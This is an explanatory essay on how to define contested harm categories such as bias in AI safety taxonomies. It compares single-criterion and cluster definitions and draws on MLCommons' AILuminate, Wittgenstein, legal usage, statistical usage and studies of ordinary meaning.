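# How to define contested harm categories such as bias in AI safety taxonomies: one criterion or a cluster of features

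## Harm categories and the two ways to define them

Developers, evaluators and regulators sort the failures of AI systems into categories such as violent crime, privacy and bias. A list of these categories is called a harm taxonomy, and each category needs a definition before anyone can count cases under it. Some definitions are easy to agree on, but those of "bias" and "harm to users" are not. To define these contested categories, people either look for a single test that every case must pass or list a cluster of features and require a case to have enough of them.

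The wording of a definition can decide whether a case counts as bias. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a woman in a dress and a man in a suit are at a formal party and that one of them is a nurse, then asks which. The chatbot picks the woman. Most nurses are women, so the guess is statistically sound. This example adapts one from the computational linguist Philip Resnik, who argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) that in many contexts it would be unacceptable to draw this inference even where the numbers support it.

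Whether the chatbot's answer is biased depends on the definition. Under a statistical definition, bias is systematic deviation from the correct value, so the answer is not biased, because it follows the real frequencies. It is biased under an ethical definition, where bias means unfair treatment, because the chatbot guessed a person's job from her sex. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), a review of the term across disciplines, points out that both definitions are reasonable and in use. The ethical definition does not cover every case of statistical bias. For example, a chatbot that consistently overestimated how many nurses wear blue at work would be biased only in the statistical sense, since a mistaken belief about scrubs treats nobody unfairly.

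### What the categories are for

One widely used taxonomy comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and universities that builds benchmarks. Its AILuminate benchmark tests general-purpose chatbots, and Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, set out the twelve hazard categories behind it:

- physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons;
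- nonphysical hazards: intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy;
- contextual hazards, which matter in some applications and not in others: specialized advice and sexual content.

The list has changed before. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* listed 13 categories. The standard for judging responses had reached version 1.4 by October 2026. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), that version keeps the same hazard taxonomy but separates the rubric for scoring a response from the rule for deciding which scores count as violations.

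MLCommons uses the term "hazards" where other lists use "harms". A hazard is a potential source of harm, while risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. Ghosh and colleagues designed the AILuminate taxonomy to sort what a chatbot writes, not to assess the risk of actual harm.

Bias is not among the twelve categories because the benchmark looks at one prompt and one reply, and MLCommons classes bias among the hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions. This reason concerns testing, and not everyone has found it decisive. The Stanford benchmark *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) made discrimination one of its six risk categories. The party question would fit into a single exchange, but one reply could not show that the chatbot generally answers this way.

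Testing is the most visible use of such a list. For an official AILuminate test, MLCommons sends a chatbot 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 per hazard, and a panel of language models marks each reply as violating or not violating. The grade depends on how the number of violations compares with that of a reference system. A chatbot with between half and one and a half times as many violations earns a "Good". A looser or tighter definition of one hazard therefore directly affects the count. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* gives the number of models benchmarked as 109. In *ailuminate global assurance* (2026), MLCommons also encourages companies to use its risk labels when they vet vendors.

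Filters, the classifiers that mark text as safe or unsafe while a system is running, use the same categories. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes one that merges the twelve hazards into seven classes so that each class has enough training examples. The filter leaves out elections and disinformation because the corresponding part of the MLCommons standard is still unstable.

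Incident records start from events and classify the harm they caused. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to read reports in a public database of AI incidents and rate each incident on 13 kinds of harm, with five levels from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". One incident can cause several kinds of harm, so the counts overlap. The scale rates incidents one at a time and, according to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, misses harms that build up across many events, such as worker displacement.

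Regulators also depend on these definitions, often on ones they did not write. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. In the opinion piece *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Office has little power over the definitions it enforces against, because providers' own criteria still partly determine what counts as safe. Those criteria differ between providers. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, adopts the MLCommons taxonomy partly because many laboratories use their own taxonomies, which makes their results hard to compare.

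### One test, or a family of cases

A condition is *necessary* for a category if every member meets it, and *sufficient* if everything that meets it is a member. The *extension* of a term is the set of cases it applies to under a given definition. For example, "triangle" has a single-criterion definition: a closed plane figure with exactly three straight sides. Each part of that criterion is necessary, the parts together are sufficient, and they determine the extension without further judgement.

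AILuminate defines defamation this way. A response violates the category if it is both verifiably false and likely to injure the reputation of a living person. A damaging but true report doesn't meet the first condition, and a lie about a fictional character doesn't meet the second. The standard still has a gap, because it lists any falsehood about a person who has been dead for at least 25 years as acceptable but doesn't classify a damaging lie about somebody who died ten years ago.

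Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that every word, like "triangle", can be defined by features common to everything it names. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he asked readers to look at board games, card games, ball games and ring-a-ring-a-roses and see whether they all had anything in common. Some games lack an opponent, as patience does, or a winner, as ring-a-ring-a-roses does. He found overlapping similarities, like those of build, eye colour and gait among members of a family, and called them family resemblances.

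A simple model of the idea has four features, A, B, C and D, and four cases: ABC, BCD, ACD and ABD. Any two cases share exactly two features, but no feature is present in all four. The cluster definition "at least three of A, B, C and D" fits every case. Under this definition, no single feature is necessary, and any three are sufficient.

A cluster definition may include a case that lacks one of the features if it has enough of the others, whereas a single-criterion definition excludes any case that lacks a required part. One can object that the cases in a cluster do have something in common, namely that each has at least three of the features, but this changes little for somebody drafting a harm category. Wittgenstein dismissed a similar argument as playing with words, because one might as well say that something runs through a whole thread, namely the overlapping of its fibres.

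The different forms of bias may share a common core, or they may have only a family likeness. Resnik's sketch of bias includes discriminatory decisions, language that perpetuates generalizations about groups, analyses built on unrepresentative data, and recommendations that ignore the individual user's context. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* proposes that all forms of bias do share one feature, which is that each breaks some possible or expected symmetry. The paper rejects defining bias as deviation from a standard, because any crime would then count as a bias for deviating from the standard of legal behaviour. But the symmetry definition deliberately covers harmless and useful biases as well as bad ones. A harm taxonomy would have to add a condition that picks out the objectionable asymmetries, and people who disagree about bias would then disagree about that condition.

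### Ambiguous, vague, clustered, contested

A term can resist definition for several reasons, and they call for different repairs.

A category term may be *ambiguous*, with more than one sense, as "bank" is. "Bias" is ambiguous too. *Defining bias in AI-systems* (2025) separates an everyday sense, close to "preference" or even "strong liking", from a technical sense in computer science and another in the social sciences. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026) applied topic modelling, a statistical method for finding themes in large bodies of text, to 6,520 articles and found that some researchers treat bias as a parameter to tune rather than a fault. Authors seldom say which sense they mean. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) surveyed 189 papers on the subject and found that 155 defined neither bias nor related terms such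 as fairness. Choosing one sense and stating it removes the ambiguity, and would settle part of the quarrel over the party guest.

A *vague* term has borderline cases even within one sense. AILuminate's hate category covers responses that "demean or dehumanize people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". A slur plainly qualifies, but a backhanded compliment about a nationality is a borderline case that closer reading will not settle. Ghosh and colleagues handle such cases through instructions to annotators, who tend to mark truly ambiguous content as benign and should flag content for review when they cannot decide.

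A term is *clustered* if its clear members share no feature that sets them apart from non-members. Clustering differs from vagueness, which concerns the unclear members. It also differs from ambiguity, because chess and football are both games in the same sense of the word.

A term may also be *contested*, meaning that people dispute its proper use, often because something depends on the outcome. Two people can agree that bias means "unfair treatment", agree on every fact about the party, and still disagree about whether it is unfair to use a person's sex as evidence of her job. More careful wording does not resolve their disagreement. In the opinion piece *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) make the same point about whole taxonomies. They argue that human choices about what to name, measure and address produce what developers present as objective risk, and affect which harms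 get attention first.

How exact a definition is is a separate question from how many criteria it uses. Some single-criterion definitions are exact and others are fuzzy, and the same is true of cluster definitions.

| | Sharp | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Single criterion | AILuminate's specialized advice: does the advice carry a disclaimer? | AILuminate's hate: does the response demean people for a sensitive characteristic? |
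| Cluster | At least three of four features, each a plain yes or no | "Game" in everyday speech |

Applying the disclaimer test takes almost no judgment. Medical, legal, financial or electoral advice passes if the response contains a disclaimer anywhere, and under the guidance, annotators should not check whether the advice is accurate. A wrong dosage with a disclaimer can therefore pass, so a precise criterion can still draw the line in the wrong place. In a cluster definition, the counting rule is only as precise as the features it counts, so it becomes vague again if one of the four is "disrespectful in tone".

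### From a notion to a score

Someone has to turn a finished definition into a procedure for labelling, and mistakes at that stage look much like mistakes in the definition. The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier proposed a scheme in 2001 that separates the two stages, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt it to AI in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. The scheme starts with the *background concept*, which is all the meanings people attach to a term. The definer uses it to make a *systematized concept*, an explicit definition that connects the term to things one can observe. *Operationalization* then produces the instruments that give labels or scores, such as annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules.

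Their worked example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept includes every social group and every idea of what demeaning means. To systematize it, the definer might select women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, then search the research literature for linguistic patterns that mark demeaning text, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The measure is the total number of times these patterns occur in an output. To operationalize it, the definer decides who will count the patterns (sociolinguists, members of the groups or crowdworkers), writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and runs a pilot. If a colleague then notices that common slurs are not among the patterns, the problem may be in the systematized concept, in which case training the annotators better will not fix it.

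Wallach and colleagues also favor the separation because policymakers, users and members of marginalized communities can debate a written definition, whereas few of them can challenge the design of a classifier.

Resnik takes bias through the same stages. His systematized concept has two elements: a choice, and the influence on that choice of information that precedes the situation at hand. He then offers a formula for harmful bias. Let *r_f(a)* be a system's full representation of an input *a*, and *r_n(a)* the same representation without the information that it would be unacceptable to use. With *D* for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and *P(o | …)* for the probabilities of the possible outputs, harmful bias is

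*B_h* = 1 / *D*( *P*(*o* | *r_f(a)*) ‖ *P*(*o* | *r_n(a)*) ).

In the party example, the information to remove is the guests' sex. Without it, the chatbot would have little basis for its guess, so the two distributions are far apart and *D* is large. But the formula uses the inverse of *D*, so this chatbot gets a low score, while a system that ignores sex altogether has *D* = 0 and gets an infinite score. This is the reverse of what Resnik describes in words. Using *D* itself would match his description, so the error is in the formula and not the concept.

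MLCommons has been trying to add bias to the harms it tests for, and its pilot study shows how much of a concept can be lost between one level and the next. Ghosh and colleagues report that the working group narrowed "bias" to the reinforcement of binary-gender stereotypes documented in the English-speaking United States. It then wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in gender and measured the difference in sentiment between the two replies. The narrowing makes the task feasible, and the group presents it as a first step. But a chatbot that assigned the woman to nursing and the man to surgery in equally warm words would show almost no difference in sentiment. The party guess would therefore pass the test, even though it is the kind of gender stereotype the systematized concept describes.

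The person defining a harm category therefore first decides whose usage the definition should follow, then drafts it as a single test or a cluster of features, and checks which known cases each draft includes and excludes. Human raters apply the drafts, followed by an AI judge, which is a language model instructed to label outputs. The person then checks whether the labels agree and whether they capture the intended concept.

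## Deciding whose usage the definition should follow

Drafters can test a definition only against somebody's use of the word. Suppose a draft definition of bias excludes the case in which a chatbot took a female party guest for a nurse. A sociologist may call this case a counterexample. A statistician may say the draft is right to exclude it, and an American employment lawyer may add that discrimination law does not apply because no employer made a decision. Each is judging the draft by a different usage, so the drafter has to choose one before collecting test cases.

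| Whose usage | Reason to follow it | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speakers | They read the published results and take the word in its everyday sense | Surveys about particular cases, dictionaries, large text collections |
| Specialists | They have studied the phenomenon and can separate cases that others confuse | Published definitions and reviews of the literature |
| Legislators and courts | Their definitions carry penalties and have met hard cases | Statutes, judgments, regulators' guidance |
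| People exposed to the harm | They notice harms that others miss, and they pay for omissions | Interviews, workshops, complaints |
| The organisation writing the taxonomy | It knows what the count is for and has to apply the category consistently | Its guidelines, and the labels its raters actually give |

### Ordinary speakers

The best-known argument for following ordinary speakers comes from Wittgenstein, who wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* that in most cases the meaning of a word is its use in the language. On this view, people could not all be wrong about what "bias" means, because nothing beyond their use of the word determines its meaning. But statisticians and judges use the word too, and the argument gives no reason to rank one group's usage above another's, so a drafter who accepts it still has to decide whose usage to follow.

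In *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, Edenberg and Wood (2023) argue that members of the public who demand an end to algorithmic bias are typically demanding an end to prejudice and injustice. Edenberg and Wood object to David Danks and Alex John London's neutral definition of bias as any deviation from a standard. No system could be free of bias in that sense, so a company could dismiss its critics as naively asking for "round squares". This is a good reason not to publish a count of neutral "biases" that readers will take for a count of injustices. But the argument rests on a claim about what the public means by "bias", which only evidence from actual speakers can support.

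Such evidence is harder to get than it looks. American judges face the same problem when they interpret a statute by its "ordinary meaning". Many consult a dictionary, and some now search a corpus (a large collection of texts) to see which words most often appear near the disputed one. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) checked whether either method matches people's own judgments, starting with a rule that bans vehicles from a park, a stock example in legal philosophy.

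Tobia divided 206 online participants into three groups and asked them whether each of ten things, such as a car, a bicycle and an airplane, was a vehicle. The first group used their own understanding of the word. The second saw only a dictionary definition, and the third saw only corpus data, which consisted of the words most common near "vehicle" and some sample sentences. For the dictionary and corpus groups, Tobia replaced "vehicle" with an invented word, "ailac", so that they could not rely on what they already knew. Most people in the first group counted bicycles, airplanes and golf carts as vehicles, but most corpus users did not, and only about half of the corpus users accepted a bus.

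In a second experiment, 82 participants rated how *prototypical* a vehicle each thing was and whether it was *technically* a vehicle. Corpus verdicts correlated at 0.93 with the prototype ratings, and dictionary verdicts correlated at 0.95 with the technical ratings. A corpus search shows how people most often use a word, and they mostly use "vehicle" to mean cars. A dictionary definition has to cover unusual cases too, so it tends to include too much.

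Tobia gave a longer list of 25 things to 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 laypeople, and legal training made little difference to their answers. Most judges who used the dictionary definition accepted a baby carrier worn on the shoulder as a vehicle, and about 81% of those who used corpus data said an airplane was not one. A final experiment, with 2,835 participants, found similar gaps for ten terms, including "weapon", "labor" and "furniture".

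Tobia counted an error whenever someone using a dictionary or corpus disagreed with the verdict of people who had used neither. The average error rate was mostly between 20% and 35%, but it reached 80% to 100% for the hardest items. These figures depend on how many speakers must agree to establish an ordinary meaning. For judges using the dictionary, the error rate was 30% if half the speakers had to agree and 51% if nine in ten did. In some cases there was hardly any ordinary verdict to match. For example, people split about evenly on whether a canoe is a vehicle.

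"Bias" is much more contested than "vehicle", but the same two distortions probably affect it. A drafter who relied on a dictionary sense such as "bent, tendency" would have to count autocorrect as biased for preferring "the" to "teh". A corpus search would favour the most reported cases, such as race and sex bias in hiring, over rarer ones, such as speech recognition that fails people who stutter. An AI judge may also favour the most reported cases, because it learned its usage from text.

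Lee and Mouritsen (2021) defend corpus methods in *The Corpus and the Critics*, recalling that they proposed them to make up for the failings of dictionaries, etymology and judges' intuition. Tobia's results support their complaint about dictionaries, and Tobia leaves open whether more sophisticated corpus searches would do better. For a harm category, it is safer to give people descriptions of particular chatbot replies and ask whether each is biased. The question should mention where the label will appear, because readers may not expect words in an official text to have their everyday senses. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People*, a later study of how laypeople read law, reports results that support a presumption of legal meaning.

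### Specialists

People often use a word without being able to tell exactly what it applies to. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell the two trees apart and he relied on them. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour.

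Tyler Burge extended the point in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979). He imagined a patient who tells his doctor that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts the correction instead of protesting that he meant something else by "arthritis". Burge concluded that the patient had been using the medical concept all along and had held a false belief about it.

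A drafter can't settle the definition of "bias" just by asking experts, as they could for "arthritis". Asking doctors works for "arthritis" because the doctors agree with one another and patients are willing to take their word. Two reviews of the research literature show that researchers are far from agreeing on what "bias" means.

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, searched the main archive of computational linguistics for papers with the keywords "bias" or "fairness". They kept those about social bias in language systems, followed citations to and from those papers, and checked the leading conferences for any they had missed. The final set contained 146 papers. They classified each paper by the harm that motivated it and, separately, by the harm its technique measured or reduced.

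Motives and techniques often did not match. Thirty papers gave as a motive *allocational* harms, in which a system distributes jobs, credit or other goods unfairly, but only four had a technique that addressed them. Stereotyping motivated 50 papers and was the target of 58 techniques. About 16% of the papers gave a vague motive or none, and 32% had no apparent moral motive and often focused on system performance instead.

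Even "racial bias" had several meanings. Some researchers used it for word representations that place African American names closer to unpleasant words. Others used it for programs that rate a sentence's emotional intensity differently when the name in it changes, or for filters that score African American English as more offensive. The filters are unfair to the people who write the text, while the word representations concern the people it describes.

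*Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* repeated the exercise for papers from 2014 onwards at four major venues for AI research. It found that 155 of 189 papers did not define bias. Of those 155, 61 gave examples of bias instead, and the other 94 gave a metric, which the review does not count as a definition. If a metric does count, about a third of the papers lack a definition, rather than four-fifths.

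The review has good reason to be strict, because a metric alone does not show what it is supposed to measure. One paper in the sample measured gender bias in image search by the difference between the numbers of men and women in the results. A search for nurses that returned nine women and one man would score as heavily biased. Another paper defined bias as favouring some people over others in ways that depart from accepted standards. By that definition, the same results might or might not be biased, depending on whether the standard is the gender balance of the actual workforce or an equal split. The review found only three papers that cited Blodgett and colleagues' call for explicit definitions when giving their own.

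Both reviews cover academic papers, and the later one screened only the first 250 search results for two of its four venues. Still, the disagreement they document is too wide for sampling to explain. It undermines the case for deferring to experts, because a drafter who picks one expert's definition over another's cannot base that choice on expertise alone.

Researchers have not converged on a definition of bias as doctors did on arthritis. They may well converge on how to measure a given disparity, but they also disagree about which disparities are unfair, and a degree in computer science gives them no special authority on that. The public knows this, so it does not defer to them on what counts as bias. For example, a woman who objects to being taken for a nurse will not withdraw her complaint on learning that the estimate was statistically unbiased.

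### Statisticians and courts

The split between disciplines is easiest to see in a document that has to serve several of them. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) wrote one such document, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement standards. They include the statistical sense of bias, systematic inaccuracy, but warn that it does not cover the full range of risks.

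American courts recognise two forms of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating somebody less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means applying a rule that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group. Under federal hiring guidelines, enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. For example, if a company hires half of its male applicants, a rate below 40% for women would fall under this threshold.

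Even within the law, courts can reach different verdicts on the same numbers. Schwartz and colleagues report that federal appeals courts disagree about whether a plaintiff must show *practical* as well as statistical significance. With enough applicants, a gap of one percentage point can be statistically significant, meaning that chance is an unlikely explanation, but too small to matter much in practice. Some courts would let such a case proceed and others would not. Disability law differs again, since a test can unlawfully screen out one disabled applicant even if disabled applicants as a group score as well as everyone else.

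Standards bodies do not use a single definition of bias either. Schwartz and colleagues cite a definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), "the degree to which a reference value deviates from the truth". Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice*, cite another ISO definition, "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people or groups". A chatbot that underestimates everybody's age by five years is biased under the first definition but not the second.

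In their primer for lawyers and judges, Emory and Grossman distinguish statistical and discriminatory bias from a third sense of the word, a system's useful tendency towards its intended output. They illustrate it with a die weighted to land on six. A gambler who secretly uses the die cheats the other players, but pupils may use an identical one without wronging anyone if their teacher has challenged them to roll as many sixes as possible by any method. The die has the same tendency in both cases, so a drafter could not tell which use was unfair by testing the die alone.

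They also claim that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias, which is doubtful. An employer who rejects a woman because women in her age group take more parental leave on average may be right about the average, but the decision still treats her less favourably because of her sex. Edenberg and Wood give the real case of COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its scores were only slightly less predictive for black men than for white men, which made it close to fair by one common statistical test, but it still wrongly flagged black defendants as high-risk far more often.

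A taxonomy might follow the law because legal definitions have real consequences and judges have refined them over decades of disputed cases. But American discrimination law applies mainly to settings such as employment, housing, education and credit, so it would not cover a chatbot's guess about a party guest. A legal definition therefore suits a taxonomy for hiring tools better than one for general-purpose chatbots. A company that sells in several countries would need more than one legal definition.

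### People exposed to the harm

Blodgett and colleagues recommend that researchers engage with the communities that language systems affect, and question the power that technologists hold over them. They argue this partly because members of those communities know things that outsiders may not. In one experiment they describe, annotators were significantly less likely to label tweets with features of African American English as offensive if they had first been told the writer's likely dialect. People who speak the dialect would have recognised it without being told. A definition of offensive language that relies on outsiders' impressions will therefore include cases that the speakers themselves would leave out.

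The choice of usage also matters because, if a category omits a harm, the developer gets a better score and the people who suffer the harm lose a way to report it. Blodgett and colleagues point to long struggles over group labels, in which dominant groups have defended what one scholar calls "the right to decide what words will mean". Interviews, workshops and records of complaints can reveal usage that dictionaries don't record.

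A drafter who takes this route needs some prior idea of the harm to know whom to invite. The research literature is a poor guide. In the ten-year review, 151 of the 189 papers dealt with gender, and 138 of those treated gender as binary. Researchers often gave the availability of labelled data as their reason. Only a few papers covered caste in India or people who stutter. A company that used this literature to decide whom to invite would repeat its omissions. An open complaints channel would help because people could report harms that the drafter had not thought to ask about.

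Affected people also disagree with one another, and some are mistaken about what a system did. Their testimony is strongest on whether a given output demeans or disadvantages them, and weaker on how often the system produces such outputs, which has to be measured.

### What the organisation needs the word for

An organisation can also stipulate what a category name means in its own taxonomy. That would make the label consistent, but the organisation would still need a reason to choose one meaning over another. The philosopher Sally Haslanger offers a way to look for that reason by distinguishing the *manifest* concept, which people believe they are applying, from the *operative* concept, which determines how they apply the word. For example, a company's guidelines might define bias as unfair treatment of any social group while its raters flag only slurs. The company would have to examine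 the raters' labels to find the operative concept, because the guidelines give only the manifest one.

Haslanger then asks which concept people ought to have, given their purposes. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes this *ameliorative inquiry* as working out which purposes the concept should serve and redesigning it to serve them. A hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to some groups needs a concept of bias that covers differences in quality, while an engineer looking for gaps in training data needs a different concept.

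The method is only as good as the purposes that go into it. A developer also has an interest in a low count, and a narrow definition serves that interest well. Publishing the purpose beside the definition lets outsiders object to either. There is a limit on the redesign, too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that a concept too far from conventional understanding risks "simply changing the subject". An organisation that measures only differences in sentiment between replies to men and women could avoid this by calling the category "gender gap in sentiment" and keeping the word "bias" for something closer to what readers expect. (Replacing a loose notion with a more exact one in this way is called explication.)

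### Disputes over the word itself

Choosing a usage does not end the argument, and some philosophers think that certain arguments of this kind never end. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, observes that people who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera both know what would make the claim true, but they may have no such common ground if they disagree about whether it is a work of art. He held that a concept is essentially contested when, among other conditions, it expresses a value judgment, covers something complex whose parts people can weigh differently, and remains open to revision as circumstances change. The rival users must also recognise that others contest their usage, and must trace it to a shared exemplar.

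Bias in the moral sense meets several of Gallie's conditions for an "essentially contested" concept. People weigh intention, outcome and accuracy differently, and new systems keep producing new kinds of cases. But Gallie had valued achievements in mind, such as art and democracy, and bias is a fault with no agreed original example. "Fairness" fits his account better. The statistical sense of bias does not fit at all, because it need not express a value judgment. Calling the whole word "essentially contested" would therefore hide the ambiguity between the two senses, which a drafter can remove, and the drafter would still have to write a definition.

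Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that people who use a word in different senses can still disagree, because each is tacitly advocating a way to use it. They call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*. A developer who calls the guess about the nurse unbiased in the statistical sense and a critic who calls it biased in the moral sense can disagree in this way. The usage that prevails in a taxonomy determines which failures the developer has to report. Much of the US federal dispute over biased chatbots also looks like a metalinguistic negotiation.

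Marques criticizes this account in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can’t Do*, arguing that metalinguistic negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. The nurse example supports her, because the developer and the critic could agree to reserve "bias" for statistical error and still disagree about whether a chatbot should guess people's jobs from their sex. Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, accepts that some value disputes are about words but thinks that Plunkett and Sundell get the direction of justification backwards when they let a word's existing social role help settle its best use. Rast instead separates a *core meaning*, the minimum that speakers need to share to coordinate, from a second kind of meaning that can remain in dispute.

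Rast's distinction suggests that a drafter could make two lists. One would contain the cases that every group counts as bias, such as a résumé filter that marks down women for being women. The other would contain the disputed cases, each with the taxonomy's ruling and the usage that the ruling follows. For hiring tools, that should usually be legal usage, and for an internal check of training data it can be statisticians' usage. If a developer publishes bias scores for a general chatbot, most readers will understand "bias" in its moral sense. In that case, ordinary speakers' judgments should set the category's general boundaries, and people exposed to the harm should supply cases that others would miss.

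### Whether bias belongs under "AI safety"

Anyone who includes bias in a safety taxonomy has decided that bias is a safety matter, but the term "AI safety" is also contested. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a single-criterion definition, the Safety Conception, under which research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Under this definition, work on harmful bias belongs to the field as fully as work on AI-assisted terrorism.

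Many researchers would accept that definition (the Safety Conception) if asked, they argue, but do not follow it in practice. Some treat the field as concerned only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems (the Catastrophic Conception). Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude philosophical work on whether AI agents might seek power. In Haslanger's terms, the Safety Conception is close to the manifest concept, the one researchers take themselves to be using, but is not always the operative concept, the one their practice follows.

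Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge the three conceptions by two purposes: a concept of AI safety should explain what unites the field's central research, and it should help to reduce harm. They note that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training text. Methods such as interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, also apply to both minor and catastrophic harms. Limiting AI safety to catastrophic harms would therefore divide research that shares causes and methods.

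Their argument about reducing harm is weaker. They compare a research community that ranks projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent with communities that rule out some projects in advance. The first community does better, but largely because they have described it as ranking projects well. A broad definition does not ensure good ranking, and real institutions may spread their money thinly or follow public attention. They also respond to the worry that work on catastrophic risks would lose priority, saying it would remain a priority wherever its merits justified that. This is reasonable, but it assumes that people can compare a small chance of disaster with a frequent, smaller injury.

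The Safety Conception also leaves the drafter of a bias category with the familiar problem of disagreement about harm. It counts bias as a safety matter only when the bias is harmful, so two people who disagree about whether the guess about the nurse harmed anybody will also disagree about whether it is a safety matter. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that safety research generally assumes its targets are harmful, and that work challenging this assumption often falls outside the field.

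Governments settle the question by setting an institution's remit. When the British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it said the institute would examine risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control over AI. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The stated priorities were serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government did not claim in the announcement that bias was harmless or rare. Three years earlier, Schwartz and colleagues had listed "AI safety" among the key words of NIST's publication on bias.

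## Writing a single-criterion definition of bias

After choosing a usage to follow and collecting some cases, the drafter writes a criterion and looks for counterexamples. These can be things that meet the criterion but are not bias, or cases of bias that don't meet it. If the drafter finds one, they can amend the wording, restrict the definition to a field where the counterexample doesn't arise, or keep the wording and accept that it departs from usage.

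Danks and London's definition of bias as "deviation from a standard" is too broad. It includes crimes, and *AI Biases as Asymmetries* gives the example of an athlete who misses the qualifying standard at a tryout. Adding the word "systematic" excludes an athlete who fails once but not a habitual burglar, so the drafter has to amend the definition again.

### The statistical definition

In statistics, bias is a property of an estimator, which is a rule for calculating an unknown quantity from a sample. If *θ* is the true value and *θ̂* is the estimate, then

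Bias(*θ̂*) = E[*θ̂*] − *θ*,

where E[*θ̂*] is the average estimate over all the samples one might have drawn.

Suppose somebody estimates the variance of a population, a measure of how widely its values spread, from five measurements. Averaging the measurements' squared distances from their own mean gives an estimate that is 20% too low on average, because the measurements lie closer to their own mean than to the population's. Dividing the sum of the squared distances by four instead of five removes the bias.

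The biased method can still be the better one. An estimator's expected squared error is the square of its bias plus its own variance, which is how much its estimates scatter from one sample to the next. If the data follow a normal distribution with a true variance of 1, dividing by five gives an expected squared error of 0.36, compared with 0.50 for dividing by four. Engineers also accept some bias to reduce variance when they discard outliers or stop training a model early. As *AI Biases as Asymmetries* points out, the bias is useful only because it reduces variance, and a model with equally low variance and less bias would generally be better.

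The formula is about as exact as a definition of bias can be, but the examples of the blue scrubs and the party guest showed that it defines harm poorly. It also needs a true value, which many outputs lack. A company could test a résumé filter by using managers' past ratings as *θ*, but if the managers underrated women, a filter that copied their ratings perfectly would have a bias of zero. The sensible fix is to restrict the statistical definition to tasks with a known answer, such as estimating ages from photographs, where it works well.

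### Differences in treatment

The international standard for AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines bias without reference to a true value. It uses the phrase Emory and Grossman quote, "systematic difference in treatment", and counts perception, representation, prediction and decision as kinds of treatment. Under this definition, a résumé filter that marks down women is biased regardless of what the managers thought of women.

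Every working classifier also treats some cases differently from others. A spam filter treats spam differently from other mail, and a hospital program that sends high-risk patients for scans first treats groups of people differently. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* uses a similar medical case to show that unequal treatment can be what a system's users want. The standard's definition is neutral, so these examples aren't a problem for it, but a drafter who copies its wording into a list of harms has to add a condition that excludes them.

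The definition also needs to specify whether "treatment" means the procedure a system applies or the result people get. A speech recogniser may run the same procedure on every voice and still work poorly for people who stutter, in which case it treats everyone alike only in the first sense.

"Bias in Computer Systems" (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, reserves the word "bias" for computer systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some individuals or groups in favour of others. A system must do so both systematically and unfairly to count as biased. Friedman and Nissenbaum discuss the Patriot missiles of the 1991 Gulf War, which became less accurate the longer their clocks ran. This error was systematic and contributed to the deaths of 28 Americans, but they do not count it as bias because it involved no unfairness. A random glitch that denies one applicant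 a loan is not bias either, because it is not systematic.

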